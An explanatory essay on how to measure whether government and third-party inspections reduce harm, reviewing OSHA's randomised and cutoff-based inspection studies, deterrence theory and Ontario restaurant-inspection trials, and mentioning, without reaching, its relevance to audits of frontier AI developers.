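# Whether third-party inspections reduce harm, and what the evidence implies for AI audits

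## What is an inspection supposed to do, and how can its effect be measured?

In an inspection, an outsider with authority checks whether a site, such as a factory, restaurant kitchen or care home, complies with a rule. The outsider is usually a government official, who can demand repairs and start the process of imposing a fine. In the United States, much of the research concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency created under a 1970 act of Congress. OSHA made about 35,800 inspections in fiscal year 2015 (Li and Singleton, 2017, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*), and state agencies made tens of thousands more the following year.

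Private bodies do similar work, called audits, often for a fee from the company they check. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies now want outside checks on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in all these fields hope the checks will reduce harm. Whether OSHA's inspections do so has been disputed since the agency began. According to *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the summary of a study that David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson planned, some people think OSHA destroys jobs without making work much safer, some think its inspections save lives cheaply, and others think they have little effect of any kind. The dispute has lasted partly because the effect of an inspection is hard to measure.

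### Who inspects, and on whose behalf

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that write voluntary technical standards. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an inspection as an examination of an object and a judgement on whether it meets the requirements. It defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and evaluating how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The two overlap, though people tend to inspect premises and audit systems and records. Certification is a third party's formal statement that an object meets the requirements. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. For example, a toy factory might hold a certificate from an audit company, which in turn holds an accreditation from a national body.

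Standards differ on who counts as a third party. ISO/IEC call the maker or owner of the object being assessed the first party, and anyone with a user's interest in it a second party. A third party is independent of the first party and has no user's interest in the object. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer protection law. But ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists government agencies and regulators as third-party auditors, along with private certification companies. A health inspector can therefore be a second party under one standard and a third party under the other.

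Whether a check reduces harm depends more on the checker's powers and who pays than on whether it is called an inspection or an audit. A state inspector has legal authority to enter without the owner's consent, and the agency can impose a penalty. A private auditor generally comes at the firm's request, is often paid by the firm, and can at most refuse a certificate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "inspection" only for checks by authorised officials in *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014). On that usage, the private check is a third-party audit. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority. The definition doesn't cover payment, so an auditor whose entire income comes from the firms it audits can still qualify. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether such fees distort what auditors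 report.

### Four routes to less harm

An inspection can change behaviour at the inspected site. Economists call this specific deterrence. An owner who has been penalised, or who expects the inspector to return, takes more care. General deterrence is the effect of the threat of enforcement on sites that no inspector has visited. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Shimshack (2007) attributes general deterrence to the regulator's reputation. When the regulator punishes one plant, managers elsewhere revise their view of what would happen to them. Shimshack found strong support in the literature for both effects, and weaker evidence that the reputation fades with time and does not extend everywhere. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) also found both effects,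 and that emissions fell along with violations.

A third way inspections can improve compliance is through advice, which requires no threat. Some owners break a rule because they do not know or understand it, and an inspector can explain it on the spot. Shimshack cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than those who did not. Knowing the rules may not have caused the higher compliance, since conscientious farmers may take more trouble to learn them. But a later American study found that facilities under more complicated hazardous waste rules violated them more often, and facilities do not choose how complicated their rules are.

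Publicity works mainly through customers and investors. A restaurant with a poor grade in the window loses diners, so its owner cleans the kitchen even if the fine is trivial. The OECD recommends rating schemes that distinguish the best performers from the worst, provided the market values a good rating and the rating stays credible. Shareholders can also put pressure on companies. Shimshack reports research on American companies in which poor environmental records lowered share prices, and falls in share prices were followed by lower releases of toxic chemicals.

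These routes show up differently in data. Deterrence and advice at a visited site look the same, since both appear as an improvement after the visit. General deterrence may not show up at all. Suppose the existence of inspectors halves injuries at every factory in a country, and a visit has no further effect. A comparison of visited and unvisited factories would then find no effect, even though the inspectorate had prevented half the injuries that would otherwise have occurred.

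### When does the threat outweigh the cost?

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory of deterrence its usual form in *Crime and punishment* (1968), which includes the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment among the things a government can set. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalled that the idea came to him when he was driving to a student's examination and running late. He weighed the likelihood and size of a parking ticket against the price of a car park, and parked illegally on the street.

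A firm that reasons in this way complies when

**cost of compliance < chance of a visit × chance of detection × penalty**

with the cost and the chance of a visit measured over the same period. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, states the simplest version, in which every visit to a violator ends in a fine. Firms differ in their costs, so a higher inspection rate or a larger fine brings in those whose costs lie just above the old threshold. How many that is depends on how costs are spread across the industry. Safety also has a private return, because an injury costs the employer something even when no inspector comes, and the relevant cost is what remains after that return.

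Suppose a factory must spend $500 a year to keep a guard on a machine. Inspectors come every two years on average, notice a missing guard four times in five, and fine the factory $4,000 when they do. The expected penalty for having no guard is 0.5 × 0.8 × $4,000, or $1,600 a year, so keeping the guard is cheaper. If inspectors come only once in fifty years, the expected penalty falls to $64 a year, and a manager who cares only about money leaves the guard off.

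Real figures can be even lower. The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, estimates in its 2026 report that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal 2025, so even if inspectors never missed anything, the expected penalty would be about $24 a year per violation. OSHA's (2026) May penalty schedule caps the penalty for a serious violation at $16,550, or an expected $87 a year at that rate of visits. A small employer who qualifies for every reduction pays $1,085, or less than $6 a year. Only the maximum for wilful or repeat violations, $165,514, would raise the expected penalty above the $500 cost of the guard.

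The 191 years are an average, and OSHA inspects some workplaces more often than others. Li and Singleton report that between August 2010 and September 2011 it inspected 16 percent of the workplaces on its lists of high-injury sites. At the 2025 average penalty, a 16 percent chance of inspection makes the expected penalty about $750 per violation, roughly thirty times that for the average workplace. After a citation, an employer who leaves the hazard in place faces up to $16,550 for each day past the deadline, generally for at most 30 days, and the maximum penalty for repeating a violation is ten times that for a first serious one. The condition can therefore fail for a factory that has never been inspected but hold easily for the same factory a month after a citation. This is a reason to expect specific deterrence even where the general threat of inspection is weak.

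Firms can also reduce the chance of detection. Heyes describes plants that set up "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of the site that make a random check less likely to hit the dirty part. In his model, more frequent inspections can backfire because they make hiding more worthwhile, whereas more thorough inspections make it less effective. He concludes that agencies should inspect less often but more thoroughly than simpler models suggest, especially where hiding is easy.

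The condition also fails in the other direction, since firms obey environmental rules much more often than the expected penalty would predict. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who modelled it in 1988. In his model, as Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain it, the regulator adjusts inspections and penalties to a firm's record. Complying today therefore leads to lighter treatment later, and can be worthwhile even when it costs more than the penalty expected in any one period. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the EPA tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Both models largely leave out managers who obey out of duty or habit. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey of pollution, safety and tax research, Shimshack concluded that deterrence cannot explain all of the recorded behaviour.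 The condition is best read as a guide to when the threat of a fine is enough by itself to make firms comply.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing injuries at inspected and uninspected sites doesn't show whether inspections work, because inspectors tend to visit the more dangerous sites. More than half of OSHA's inspections in fiscal 2015 were classed as "unprogrammed". Of these, 912 followed a fatal or catastrophic accident, 9,037 followed a worker's complaint, and 4,705 followed a referral from someone outside the workforce. The programmed inspections went mostly to dangerous industries or workplaces. Inspected sites will therefore have more injuries than others even if every inspection does some good, and the comparison could make inspections appear to cause injuries. Adjusting for size, industry and past injuries only partly solves the problem, because a complaint often reflects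 something that no dataset records.

Comparing each site with its own past produces the opposite error. Imagine a hundred identical workshops with a long-run average of six injuries a year. By chance, some have ten in a particular year and others have two. If inspectors visit the workshops that had ten, those workshops will average about six the year after, a 40 percent fall that the inspectors did not cause. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it may have affected some of the early research. A 1981 study found that citations cut the days lost to injury by 23 percent in plants with more than 200 workers, but Li and Singleton warn that a bad year may have both prompted the inspections and made the improvement likely.

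### Four designs that do better

The cleanest remedy is for an agency with more eligible sites than its inspectors can visit to choose among them at random. Researchers then compare the chosen sites with the rest. With enough sites in each group, both have the same mix of careless managers, old machines and recent bad luck, so regression to the mean affects them equally and does not distort the comparison. California's workplace regulator chose sites this way, as did OSHA for its largest programme outside construction. The comparison does not measure general deterrence, because the sites that were not chosen face the same threat of inspection as the chosen sites did before the selection.

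Regression discontinuity compares workplaces just above and just below a cutoff instead of relying on random selection. From 1999, OSHA put workplaces on its primary inspection list if their rate of injuries serious enough to cause time off, restricted duties or a transfer exceeded a cutoff, which in one cycle was 15 cases per 100 full-time workers. A workplace at 15.1 differs little from one at 14.9, so a gap in their later injury rates suggests that inspections had an effect. Li and Singleton found that exceeding the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points. The comparison would be unreliable if employers underreported injuries to stay below the cutoff, but they had to report before OSHA set it, and there is no cluster of workplaces just below it in the data. The estimated effect of inspections applies only to workplaces near the cutoff and is weak evidence about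 very safe or very dangerous ones.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that is inspected with the change over the same period in a group that is not. If injuries fall from 8 to 6 per 100 workers in a region that begins inspections, and from 8 to 7 in a neighbouring region that does not, the estimated effect is a fall of 1 injury per 100 workers. This estimate is valid only if injury rates in both regions would have changed by the same amount without inspections. That is doubtful when a government starts inspecting because of an unusually bad year, since injuries would probably have fallen afterwards anyway.

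Timing designs estimate the effect of inspections from when they happen. Several early OSHA studies compared workplaces inspected early in the year with those inspected late, reasoning that the first group had more time to fix problems. They found no effect, apart from a small one in 1973. Li and Singleton note that the comparison probably made inspections look less effective, because the workplaces inspected first had higher accident rates. Other timing studies track behavior week by week as the inspection hazard changes, meaning the chance that an inspection comes in a given week if it has not come yet. These studies can detect a response to the threat of inspection, provided that nothing else changes on the same schedule.

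### From assignment to inspection

Even when inspections are assigned by lottery or cutoff, inspectors do not always follow the plan. Suppose a regulator randomly assigns 500 of 1,000 warehouses to inspection. Its staff inspect only 300 of them, or 60 percent. They also inspect 50 of the other 500, or 10 percent, after accidents or complaints. A year later, the injury rate is 5.5 per 100 workers in the assigned group and 6.0 in the other.

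The difference of 0.5 between the full groups is the intention-to-treat effect, which includes the warehouses that inspectors never reached. It would be a mistake to drop those and compare only the 300 with the rest, because the staff may have gone first to the worst places or the nearest ones, and the balance that the draw created would be gone. The assignment raised the share of inspected warehouses by 50 percentage points, from 10 to 60. If it changed injuries only by way of those extra visits, the effect of one visit is

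**0.5 ÷ 0.50 = 1.0 fewer injury per 100 workers**

This second number, the effect on the inspected, applies only to the warehouses that were visited because of the draw, not to the 50 that an accident or complaint would have brought to the inspectors' attention anyway. It measures what a visit does. A regulator deciding whether the programme as run is worth its budget should use the first number.

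The division rests on two assumptions. Selecting a site in the draw must not stop inspectors from visiting it if they would otherwise have done so, and assignment must have no effect except through a visit. If the regulator published the list and the owners on it made improvements before any visit, the formula would wrongly attribute the list's effect to the visits. OSHA's plan avoided one version of this problem. The agency sent a warning letter to every workplace with more than 7 serious cases per 100 workers, so employers just above and just below the cutoff of 15 had all received it.

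Scaling up also magnifies chance error. Because the jump is 22.7 points, Li and Singleton in effect multiply the gap at the cutoff by more than four. A raw gap of roughly 0.4 fewer cases per 100 full-time workers becomes an estimate of 1.792 fewer.

### Which outcomes count as harm

Any of these designs can accurately measure the wrong outcome. Paperwork, such as training logs, written policies or an official status of "compliant", is the least direct measure of harm. Heyes points out that agencies tend to class a polluter as compliant until the agency has shown otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Box-ticking means improving documents or scored items without reducing the underlying hazard.

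Violation scores come a step closer to measuring an inspection's effect, because they are based on what an inspector found at the site. But they also depend on how hard the inspector looked and which sites the agency chose, and targeting the worst sites makes the whole industry look worse than it is. The OECD therefore advises governments never to judge an agency by the violations it finds or the fines it imposes, and suggests occasional surveys of randomly chosen businesses as a check. A count of violators also doesn't show how serious the violations are. Heyes cites another early American estimate that 65 percent of industrial sources broke air pollution limits, but only 11 percent of the time, with excess emissions equal to 10 percent of the standard.

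Better evidence comes from observing what a firm does, such as whether the guard is on the machine, whether the cook washes her hands, or what the chimney emits. This evidence is most convincing when the observer has no stake in the result and the firm does not know which day's observations will count. A back-check, which is a second, independent measurement, shows whether an auditor's report was true.

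Injuries and deaths are direct measures of harm, but the records of them are imperfect. Employers report their own injuries, and American employers reported nearly 3.1 million work-related injuries and illnesses for 2024. The AFL-CIO estimates that 5.0 to 7.5 million occur each year in private industry alone. An inspection can also change what employers record, because OSHA's inspectors check the injury log. Afterwards, an employer may record cases it would previously have left out, or leave some out to avoid another inspection. Li and Singleton looked for signs of such omissions among workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year. Citations for bad record-keeping were rare and about equally common on both sides of the cutoff, at 0.32 percent above it and 0.35 percent below, so there was no sign that the first inspection had led employers to hide injuries.

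Deaths are much harder to conceal, but they are too rare for most studies. The American rate in 2024 was 3.3 per 100,000 workers. At that rate, there would be about three deaths a year in a trial of 1,000 workplaces with 100 workers each. Even if an inspection programme prevented half of them, researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance.

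## Do workplace safety inspections prevent injuries?

The best evidence on injuries comes from studies of two American regulators that chose some of their inspections at random. Both studies covered dangerous industries and found that injuries fell by about 9 percent at inspected workplaces. The larger study's result is less certain than this agreement suggests, because many inspections came late or never happened. A third trial found no clear effect.

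### California's random inspections

In 1993, California ordered its workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, to carry out some inspections at random. According to Capital & Main, a California news outlet, the state wanted better compliance and did not design the order as an experiment, but the random selection made one possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA picked at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 that were eligible but not picked.

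Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers took both figures from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees' treatment and lost wages. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 2 to 16 percent for the number of injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for their cost. The larger fall in cost may mean that inspections mainly prevented severe injuries, but with intervals this wide the difference could also be chance.

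The study fell short of a randomised trial because the researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked, but not the list it had picked them from. They therefore matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Some of these controls may have been firms that Cal/OSHA selected but its inspectors decided not to visit. For this reason CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's evidence-review service, rates the evidence as moderate in its review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. CLEAR also notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference less likely.

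Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival. But an average effect near zero can include gains at some firms and losses at others. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared plants that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with similar inspected plants that it did not fine. When fines were below $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5 percent relative to the unfined plants and the chance of closure halved. When fines were higher, employment fell by about 1 percent and the chance of closure rose by 70 percent. Watson suggests that low fines tend to go with cheap repairs that managers had wrongly thought unprofitable, and high fines with expensive repairs. Because the plants were matched statistically rather than fined at random, other differences between them may explain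 part of the result.

### How the federal lottery worked

OSHA's lottery was part of Site-Specific Targeting, a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. The researchers who had studied California obtained the programme's lists for 2001 to 2010.

1. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, nearly all with at least 40 employees, and asked for their injury figures for the previous year.
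2. The next year, it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 cases per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. The average for all private workplaces was 2.3.
3. Each of OSHA's 81 area offices received the names of the primary-list workplaces in its territory. If an office could not inspect them all, it entered the number it could manage, and software selected that many at random.
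4. An office that finished early asked for another random batch. Once it had worked through the whole primary list, it started on the secondary list in the same way.
5. Inspectors arrived unannounced, explained that the site had a relatively high injury rate, and walked through it looking for hazards. They then discussed violations and the site's safety programme with managers. If they had found violations, OSHA issued a citation a few weeks later, usually with a fine.

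Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, kept only the lists from which an office had selected some workplaces but not all. These lists contained 6,977 entries that the software selected for inspection and 9,164 that it did not, with some workplaces appearing in more than one year. OSHA had later injury figures for 85 percent of the entries, and the share was almost identical in the two groups, so missing data probably did not distort the comparison.

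The main outcome was the number of lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that kept someone off work. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 of them over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

### Why the same lottery gives both 3 percent and 9 percent

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, reports a much smaller effect. Its summary follows the analysis plan that the researchers had posted in advance, under which selection for inspection reduced lost-time injuries by 3 percent over four years (p = 0.07). If selection had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

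The 3 percent is the intention-to-treat effect, and the 9 percent is the effect on the inspected. They are far apart because selection changed who got a visit less than one might expect, as figures in the appendix by Johnson and colleagues show:

| Years after the year of the list | Selected workplaces inspected so far | Other workplaces inspected so far | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
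| 0 | 18% | 0% | 18 |
| 1 | 73% | 6% | 67 |
| 2 | 76% | 17% | 59 |
| 3 | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| 4 | 78% | 28% | 50 |

Inspectors made few visits in the first year because OSHA issued its lists between April and August. According to an earlier report, *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017), some visits never took place because inspectors could not find the workplace or because their office got permission to leave a batch unfinished. Inspectors also visited many of the control workplaces in later years.

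Arnold Ventures adjusts only for the selected workplaces that were not inspected. About 80 percent were inspected, and dividing the 3 percent reduction in injuries by 0.8 gives roughly 4 percent, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. This estimate is conservative, as the foundation says, because it ignores inspections in the control group. Any injuries those inspections prevented would narrow the difference between the two groups.

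In one version of the published analysis, selection prevented 0.178 lost-time injuries a year, or 3.8 percent. The gap in the table averages about 50 percentage points over the five years, so dividing 0.178 by 0.50 gives a rough estimate of 0.36 injuries a year. That is 1.8 over five years, or nearly 8 percent. The published adjustment gives 2.4 injuries and 9 percent. Most of the difference between 3 and 9 percent therefore comes from who was visited and when, not from different findings about injuries.

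The adjustment does not make the evidence stronger. The published analysis covers one more year than the foundation's summary. Its intention-to-treat estimate is a 3.5 percent fall with a standard error of 1.7, which just passes the usual test of significance. A difference-in-differences version gives 3.3 percent with the same standard error, right at the threshold. The researchers posted their plan in July 2015 and revised it in January 2016, partly to lengthen the follow-up from three years to four. Selection probably cut lost-time injuries by 3 or 4 percent in all of these versions, but the lottery alone does not rule out an effect close to zero.

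*Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) reports estimates that a lost-time injury has a social cost of about $53,500 and that an inspection has a benefit of roughly $125,000, about 35 times what it cost OSHA. The benefit figure depends on the estimate that each inspection prevents 2.4 injuries, and the ratio leaves out what employers spent on removing hazards.

### What happened near the cutoff?

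Li and Singleton studied the same programme but used the primary-list cutoff instead of the lottery. They estimated 1.79 fewer cases of time off, restricted duties or transfer per 100 full-time workers in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle. The rate near the cutoff was about 8, so this is a fall of roughly 20 percent. On average, an inspection at the cutoff added five citations and about $6,200 in penalties.

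Li and Singleton also repeated the comparison in two cases where the cutoff should have made no difference. The first used states that reported injuries to OSHA but did not take part in the programme, and the second used injury figures for 1996, which OSHA never used to choose sites. Inspections and injuries did not change significantly at the cutoff in either case. This makes it less likely that something else about the cutoff produced the main result.

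The result has several weaknesses. The estimates for the second and third years after the cycle are slightly above zero and imprecise, so the benefit may have lasted only a year. Neither the total number of recorded cases nor lost-time cases alone fell significantly. The estimates by industry are a fall of 1.05 in manufacturing, a rise of 0.63 in health services and a fall of 0.12 elsewhere, none significantly different from zero. The case for an effect in manufacturing rests instead on the finding that inspected factories were more likely than others to end up with low injury rates. All three industry estimates are also smaller than the overall fall of 1.79, which suggests that the overall figure is unstable.

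In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues report their own cutoff analysis. Workplaces just above either the primary or the secondary cutoff had 7 percent fewer lost-time injuries the following year than those just below (p = 0.02). Crossing the primary cutoff raised the chance of inspection by 31 percentage points, which implies that an inspection reduces these injuries by about 22 percent. That is close to Li and Singleton's figure but more than twice the lottery estimate. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the cutoff and lottery estimates differ because the cutoff estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff and covers one year instead of five. If inspections have most of their effect early on, both estimates could be right, with injuries falling by about 20 percent in the first year and 9 percent over five years.

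Li and Singleton found no change in injuries for the secondary list, but their comparison involved so few extra inspections that they could hardly have detected an effect. Many area offices never started on that list. Li and Singleton included those offices' territories, so crossing the secondary cutoff raised the chance of inspection by only 3.8 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues left those territories out, so crossing it raised the chance by 30 points, and they found that injuries fell by about 8 percent (p = 0.09).

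Li and Singleton also calculate that an inspection of a workplace with 40 employees stops being worthwhile if compliance costs the employer more than about $7,800 to $43,700, depending on the value placed on an injury. They count one year of benefits and leave out savings to social insurance.

### Trials and reviews with less clear results

The Department of Labor commissioned a separate trial of the same programme, which Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*. In the trial, 840 workplaces were assigned to a warning letter and an inspection, and 425 served as controls. Inspectors visited 73 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the controls. Afterwards, the rate of cases leading to time off, restricted duties or a transfer was 5.9 per 100 workers in the first group and 6.4 in the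 controls, a difference of 7 percent. The confidence interval runs from a 25 percent fall to a 10 percent rise.

This result, often described as a null, is compatible with everything the lottery study found. The evaluators had later injury figures for only 572 of the 1,265 workplaces, too few to detect an effect of 3 or 4 percent. On a later visit, inspectors found violations at 65.6 percent of the assigned workplaces and 65.1 percent of the controls. In another part of the trial, workplaces assigned to receive only a letter had almost the same injury rate as their controls.

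Peto and colleagues ran a cutoff study using a single year of OSHA's survey, collected in 2007, and found no significant effect. Li and Singleton also found none when they restricted their own data to that year. Their main estimate therefore depends on combining many years of data, but these results don't refute it, because a single year includes few workplaces near the cutoff.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. In Ontario, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned manufacturers with poor claims records to an inspection, a safety consultation or neither, and found no detectable difference in later compensation claims. Mischke and colleagues (2013), in a Cochrane review of enforcement tools, concluded that inspections seem to reduce injuries in the long run but not in the short run, and rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low. Tompa and colleagues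 (2016), in a systematic review, found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a penalty, and moderate evidence that inspections without a penalty have no effect.

Li and Singleton's finding about timing is the opposite of Cochrane's, since their effect appeared in the first year and then disappeared. The early studies that compared firms inspected at different times of the year can't resolve this disagreement because, as CLEAR points out, they capture only injuries in about the first nine months after an inspection.

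### Do employers just report fewer injuries?

Employers report their workers' injuries to OSHA themselves, so a drop in reported injuries after an inspection could just mean that employers are leaving more of them out. In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues review research showing that small firms report injuries less completely than large ones, and that sudden injuries such as amputations are recorded more reliably than those that develop slowly, such as hearing loss.

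Constant under-reporting would not create a false effect, because it would lower the count in both groups. Under-reporting could create one only if inspections led employers to record a smaller share of injuries. If inspections lead employers to record a larger share, the figures understate any real improvement.

The California study best answers the objection. It counted injuries from compensation claims rather than OSHA logs, and these fell by about the same 9 percent. Employers can discourage claims too, but an injured worker who needs treatment or replacement wages has a reason to file one even if the employer leaves the injury out of the log. Compensation records from Washington State also suggest that inspections reduce injuries, though less convincingly. According to the trade article *The evidence is in*, claims fell by about 25 percent at businesses that inspectors had cited and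 by 5 percent at those with no enforcement. But the state did not choose the cited businesses at random, so some may have been returning to normal after a bad year.

In the federal study, Johnson and colleagues counted only lost-time injuries, which are harder to leave out of records than minor ones. They cite a comparison of Minnesota employers' 2003 survey answers with compensation records, which found no systematic under-reporting. When they excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated effect of selection rose from 3.5 to 4.0 percent. This test is imperfect because inspections uncover bad records, and it removed 7 percent of the selected workplaces but only 4 percent of the controls. Under-reporting may still distort the federal estimate, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall in injuries.

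### Effects beyond the inspected site

An inspection may also affect safety at sites that weren't inspected. Johnson and colleagues used the lottery to test this in their 2017 report. When OSHA inspected one of a company's sites, the rate of lost-time injuries over the next four years fell by 2.2 percent at the company's other sites, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region. Companies have a reason to warn their other sites, since OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat if it has cited another of the company's sites under the same standard in the previous three years. The researchers found no significant effect on other companies nearby, even those in the same industry.

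The 2023 paper tests whether the threat of inspection alone reduces injuries. Among workplaces not selected in the lottery, those just above a cutoff had faced a much higher chance of inspection than those just below, but their injury rates the following year were no different. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the threat had little effect in this programme, but the finding is weak evidence about general deterrence elsewhere. OSHA did not tell employers that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so most managers would not have known that their chance of inspection had gone up.

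### Which workplaces should inspectors visit?

OSHA chose workplaces by their injury rate two years earlier. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors elsewhere. They randomly split the workplaces in the lottery into two halves and used one half to build two statistical models, one to predict how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection and the other to predict how many an inspection would prevent. The models used about 30 facts about each workplace, including its size, industry, past injuries and past complaints. They then checked the predictions against the other half, and repeated the process with 250 different splits.

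Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many injuries as the actual programme, and inspecting those with the largest predicted benefit would have prevented 2.2 times as many. A much simpler rule, picking the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years, would have prevented 1.9 times as many. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

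The simple rule does nearly as well as the models partly because a single year of injuries is a poor measure of how dangerous a workplace is. Conversable Economist explains that a firm that has one bad year in twenty and quickly fixes the problem can end up on OSHA's list, but inspecting it achieves little. Size probably matters too. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate, whereas the alternative rules rank them by the number of injuries and so favour large workplaces, where the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries.

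A real agency would gain somewhat less, because it has to predict the future from the past. When the researchers built their models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those for 2007 to 2010, the estimated benefit at workplaces with the most predicted injuries was 0.79 fewer injuries a year, compared with 0.97 using data from all ten years. For workplaces with the largest predicted benefit, the estimate fell from 0.66 to 0.59 and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

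All these rules also depend on employers' injury reports. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* objects that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully. Such targeting also misses firms that report inaccurately and firms whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. A model trained on reported injuries would miss the same firms, and a rule that employers could predict would give them more reason to under-report. One safeguard is to keep choosing some sites at random, which would also let OSHA test whether a new rule worked.

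OSHA still selects workplaces for inspection mainly by their reported injury rates. It updated the programme in May 2025 (ISHN, *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates*, 2025). Under the current criteria, a workplace can qualify through its 2023 rate or through a high rate that rose between 2021 and 2023 (Safety+Health, *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program*). The second criterion uses three years of data to find workplaces that are getting worse, so a workplace that has been dangerous for years without getting worse can qualify only through its 2023 rate alone.

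## Do food inspections and hygiene grades prevent illness?

Food inspectors visit far more often than workplace inspectors do. Tennessee requires two inspections of every restaurant each year, and Ontario requires three of every high-risk kitchen, whereas federal OSHA could reach the average workplace only once in 191 years. Researchers therefore have no large group of uninspected restaurants to use as controls, so they have tested whether extra visits help and whether kitchens become safer when customers can see the results. Canadian trials of extra visits found no clear benefit, and a randomised trial in Seattle found no fall in illness after the county introduced public ratings. The best-known evidence that grades prevent illness comes from Los Angeles, where hospital admissions fell 20 percent after the grades were introduced, but that fall probably reflects the end of a salmonella outbreak.

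### Do extra visits make kitchens safer?

In 2006, health officials in Hamilton, Ontario, randomly assigned high-risk premises, such as full-service restaurants, to three, four or five routine inspections a year. The extra visits made no clear difference, according to *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance* (Newbold, McKeary and colleagues, 2008). Critical infractions in the table are those that most directly affect food safety, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature.

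| Routine visits in 2006 | Premises planned | Premises analysed | Business days between visits | Critical infractions per visit | Return visits per routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | the rest | 242 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Four | 110 | 76 | 54 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Five | 110 | 56 | 43 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The three groups may no longer have been comparable by the end of the year. Some premises had closed or changed hands, and the researchers moved premises to a lower-frequency group when inspectors missed their target. If inspectors who were short of time skipped the fifth visit to clean kitchens but not to dirty ones, the five-visit group would have ended up with a larger share of dirty kitchens, which could hide a benefit from the extra visits. An intention-to-treat comparison, which analyzes premises in the groups they were first assigned to, would have avoided this problem.

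The counts are also small, with 112 critical infractions in the three-visit group and 55 in the five-visit group. Even if the groups were comparable, the true rate per visit with five inspections could be from about 9 percent lower to about 74 percent higher than with three.

Newbold and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier randomised study in Ottawa-Carleton, also in Ontario, where more frequent inspections did not improve sanitary conditions.

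The Hamilton trial was far too small to measure an effect on illness. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) reports that investigators in Tennessee, which had about 13,000 restaurants, traced outbreaks between 1999 and 2002 to 49 restaurants with inspection records. That is about one outbreak a year for every thousand restaurants. At that rate, the 374 premises in the Hamilton analysis would have had about one outbreak every three years. To detect a halving of outbreaks, researchers would need to follow roughly 50,000 restaurants in each group for a year.

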